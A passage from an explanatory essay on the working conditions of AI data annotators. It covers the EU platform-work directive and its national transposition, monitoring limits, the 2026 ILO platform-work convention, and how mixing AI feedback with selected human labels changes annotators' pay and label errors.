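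In 2022, France's highest court reached the opposite result in a case about Click and Walk, an app that paid people for similar errands. Users could abandon a task at any time, and the company could not supervise them while they worked. The company checked the results and could refuse to pay, but the court did not consider this enough to make users employees. By that reasoning, gold questions alone might not make annotators employees, but screen recorders and idle alerts would strengthen their claim to be employees.

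### How far the directive reaches

The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based and whichever country's law its contracts name. It covers an annotator in Vienna working for a US platform, but not one in Nairobi working for the same one. An annotator in Nairobi who uses a borrowed Spanish account is not covered either, although they would appear in the platform's records to be covered.

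The European Union's rules may cover a platform even if it says it sells finished datasets rather than connecting clients with workers. The preamble mentions microwork platforms and states that the recipient of a service can be the platform itself or another company in its group. The preamble guides judges but does not bind them, so a court may have to settle the point. Countries must give workers hired through an intermediary the same protection, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by hiring that way.

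Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which summarizes in Hungarian a count by the news site EUobserver. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted the same countries except Lithuania. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met some of the requirements. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

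If a country has not put a directive into national law, workers there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy met the deadline. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively," according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to court, and Germany was fined €34 million in 2025 for being late in adopting a different directive. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing protections through their new laws, Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026) reports.

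Regulators can already act against some automated removals. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A fine of that size might lead an annotation platform to review its removals before its workers have the new rights. It might also lead a platform to stop hiring in Europe, which would make the pool of annotators less diverse.

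### Limits on monitoring and the need to catch fraud

The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to collect data about people when they are not working or offering to work, or to process their private conversations or data about their emotional state. A screen recorder that captures a private message could easily break these rules. The European Union doesn't accept workers' consent as a defense, because people who depend on a platform often can't refuse freely.

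These bans still allow the most useful identity check, in which a platform compares an annotator's face with a photo that the same person supplied earlier. This can expose a borrowed account, but data protection law must also permit it. The preamble calls reliable identity checks essential because people rent out delivery accounts to undocumented migrants and minors.

However, platforms are not allowed to identify people by searching a database of stored faces. Such a search could show that one person controls 40 accounts. Platforms would instead have to look for duplicate tax numbers, payment details or identity documents, which a careful fraudster can vary.

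Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another and must not monitor it. This would help annotators organize and compare their treatment, but it would also help them share gold questions. Platforms could respond by replacing gold questions more often and relying more on repeated pairs, which are harder for a group to identify.

Giving annotators written reasons for a suspension would conflict with the rule that reviewers on OpenAI projects may not tell annotators why they suspect AI use. If software helped make the decision to suspend someone in the EU, the platform would have to explain that decision. It could probably say that an answer closely matched a chatbot's without publishing the full list of signs it uses to detect AI use. Some cheaters would still learn from the explanation, but honest annotators would have a specific claim to respond to.

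The directive's treatment of keystroke logging is less clear. The preamble classifies keystroke data as "biometrics-based," but the directive does not ban all keystroke logging. Platforms will still have to justify it under general data protection law, which is hard because typing reveals so little about how carefully someone read two responses.

### Rights for annotators elsewhere

On June 12, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, the *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and that it covers data labeling. The convention lets workers request a written explanation and a review, with appropriate human involvement, when an automated decision suspends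 them or denies them pay.

The treaty guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments must consider whether to extend it to other workers, so freelance annotators may gain a better appeals process without higher pay. Delegates also ran out of time to finish more detailed recommendations.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and those countries must also pass laws to give it effect, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Annotators will therefore see no change until their own governments act. The United States, where many of the largest AI developers and vendors are based, voted against the treaty. Vendors could also send work to countries that don't ratify it. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, discusses this kind of forum shopping.

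Some workers outside Europe have already used European data law to request their personal data. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped moderators in Kenya and Nigeria send requests to outsourcing companies with links to Europe. The companies supplied employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the workers had never received copies of. The study covers only four cases, and the workers were content moderators rather than annotators.

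Annotators could use similar requests to learn about their labels as well as their contracts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. The same reasoning might cover an annotator's labels and quality scores. If enough annotators pooled their records, researchers wouldn't need the platform's cooperation to study how working conditions affect labels. Companies would probably resist, citing their clients' confidentiality.

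### AI feedback and selected human labels

Developers can also avoid many of these problems by buying fewer human labels and relying more on AI feedback. In *RLAIF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues used human feedback to train some models to write summaries and AI feedback to train others. People preferred the summaries from models trained with AI feedback to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for models trained with human feedback. These models are now old, and the researchers still needed people to judge the summaries.

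A cheaper compromise sends people only the pairs that an AI is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a language model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. The method automatically reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's scores. It asks people about other pairs where the scores conflict with the label or barely differ between the responses. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and those most likely to be right, and repeats the process.

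On two datasets, this matched the results of full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. Language models trained on the selected labels outperformed those trained on a full set of human labels. This could be either because the human labels contained careless errors or because AI labels are more consistent, which may make them easier to learn from.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Lester James Miranda and colleagues instead train a model to predict which mix of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model. Their mixes beat purely human or purely AI labels by 7–13% on a standard test of reward models. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so the hardest pairs may not always be the best use of an annotator's time.

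When there are fewer human labels, the conditions under which each one is made probably matter more. The pairs of responses left for humans to compare tend to be difficult, and annotators paid per comparison gain the most from taking shortcuts on difficult pairs. If an AI takes over the easy pairs and the rest need 30 minutes each, a careful annotator's earnings at $2 per comparison fall from $10 to $4 an hour, while someone who picks the longer response in 3 minutes still earns $40 an hour.

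Sending only the hardest pairs to people may not increase the total number of human errors. Suppose a developer has 100,000 pairs and sends the hardest 7,000 to people who guess on 40% of them. About half of those guesses, or 1,400 labels, will be wrong, whether or not people also label the other 93,000. But in Xu and colleagues' method, the human corrections help train the next reward model, which is used to help decide which other labels to trust, so the errors can spread.

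The savings would pay for better conditions. At $5 per label, 100,000 human labels cost $500,000. A developer that bought only 7,000 could pay $20 for each and still save about $360,000. At the rate in the earlier examples, $20 pays for an hour of careful work.

Even better-paid annotators can't correct errors they never see. If an AI always favors longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, so the biased labels will look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the labels that look most reliable, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or under 100 pairs in this example. If the AI were wrong on 5% of those pairs, people would see at most about five of its mistakes, and an annotator in a hurry could easily approve them all.
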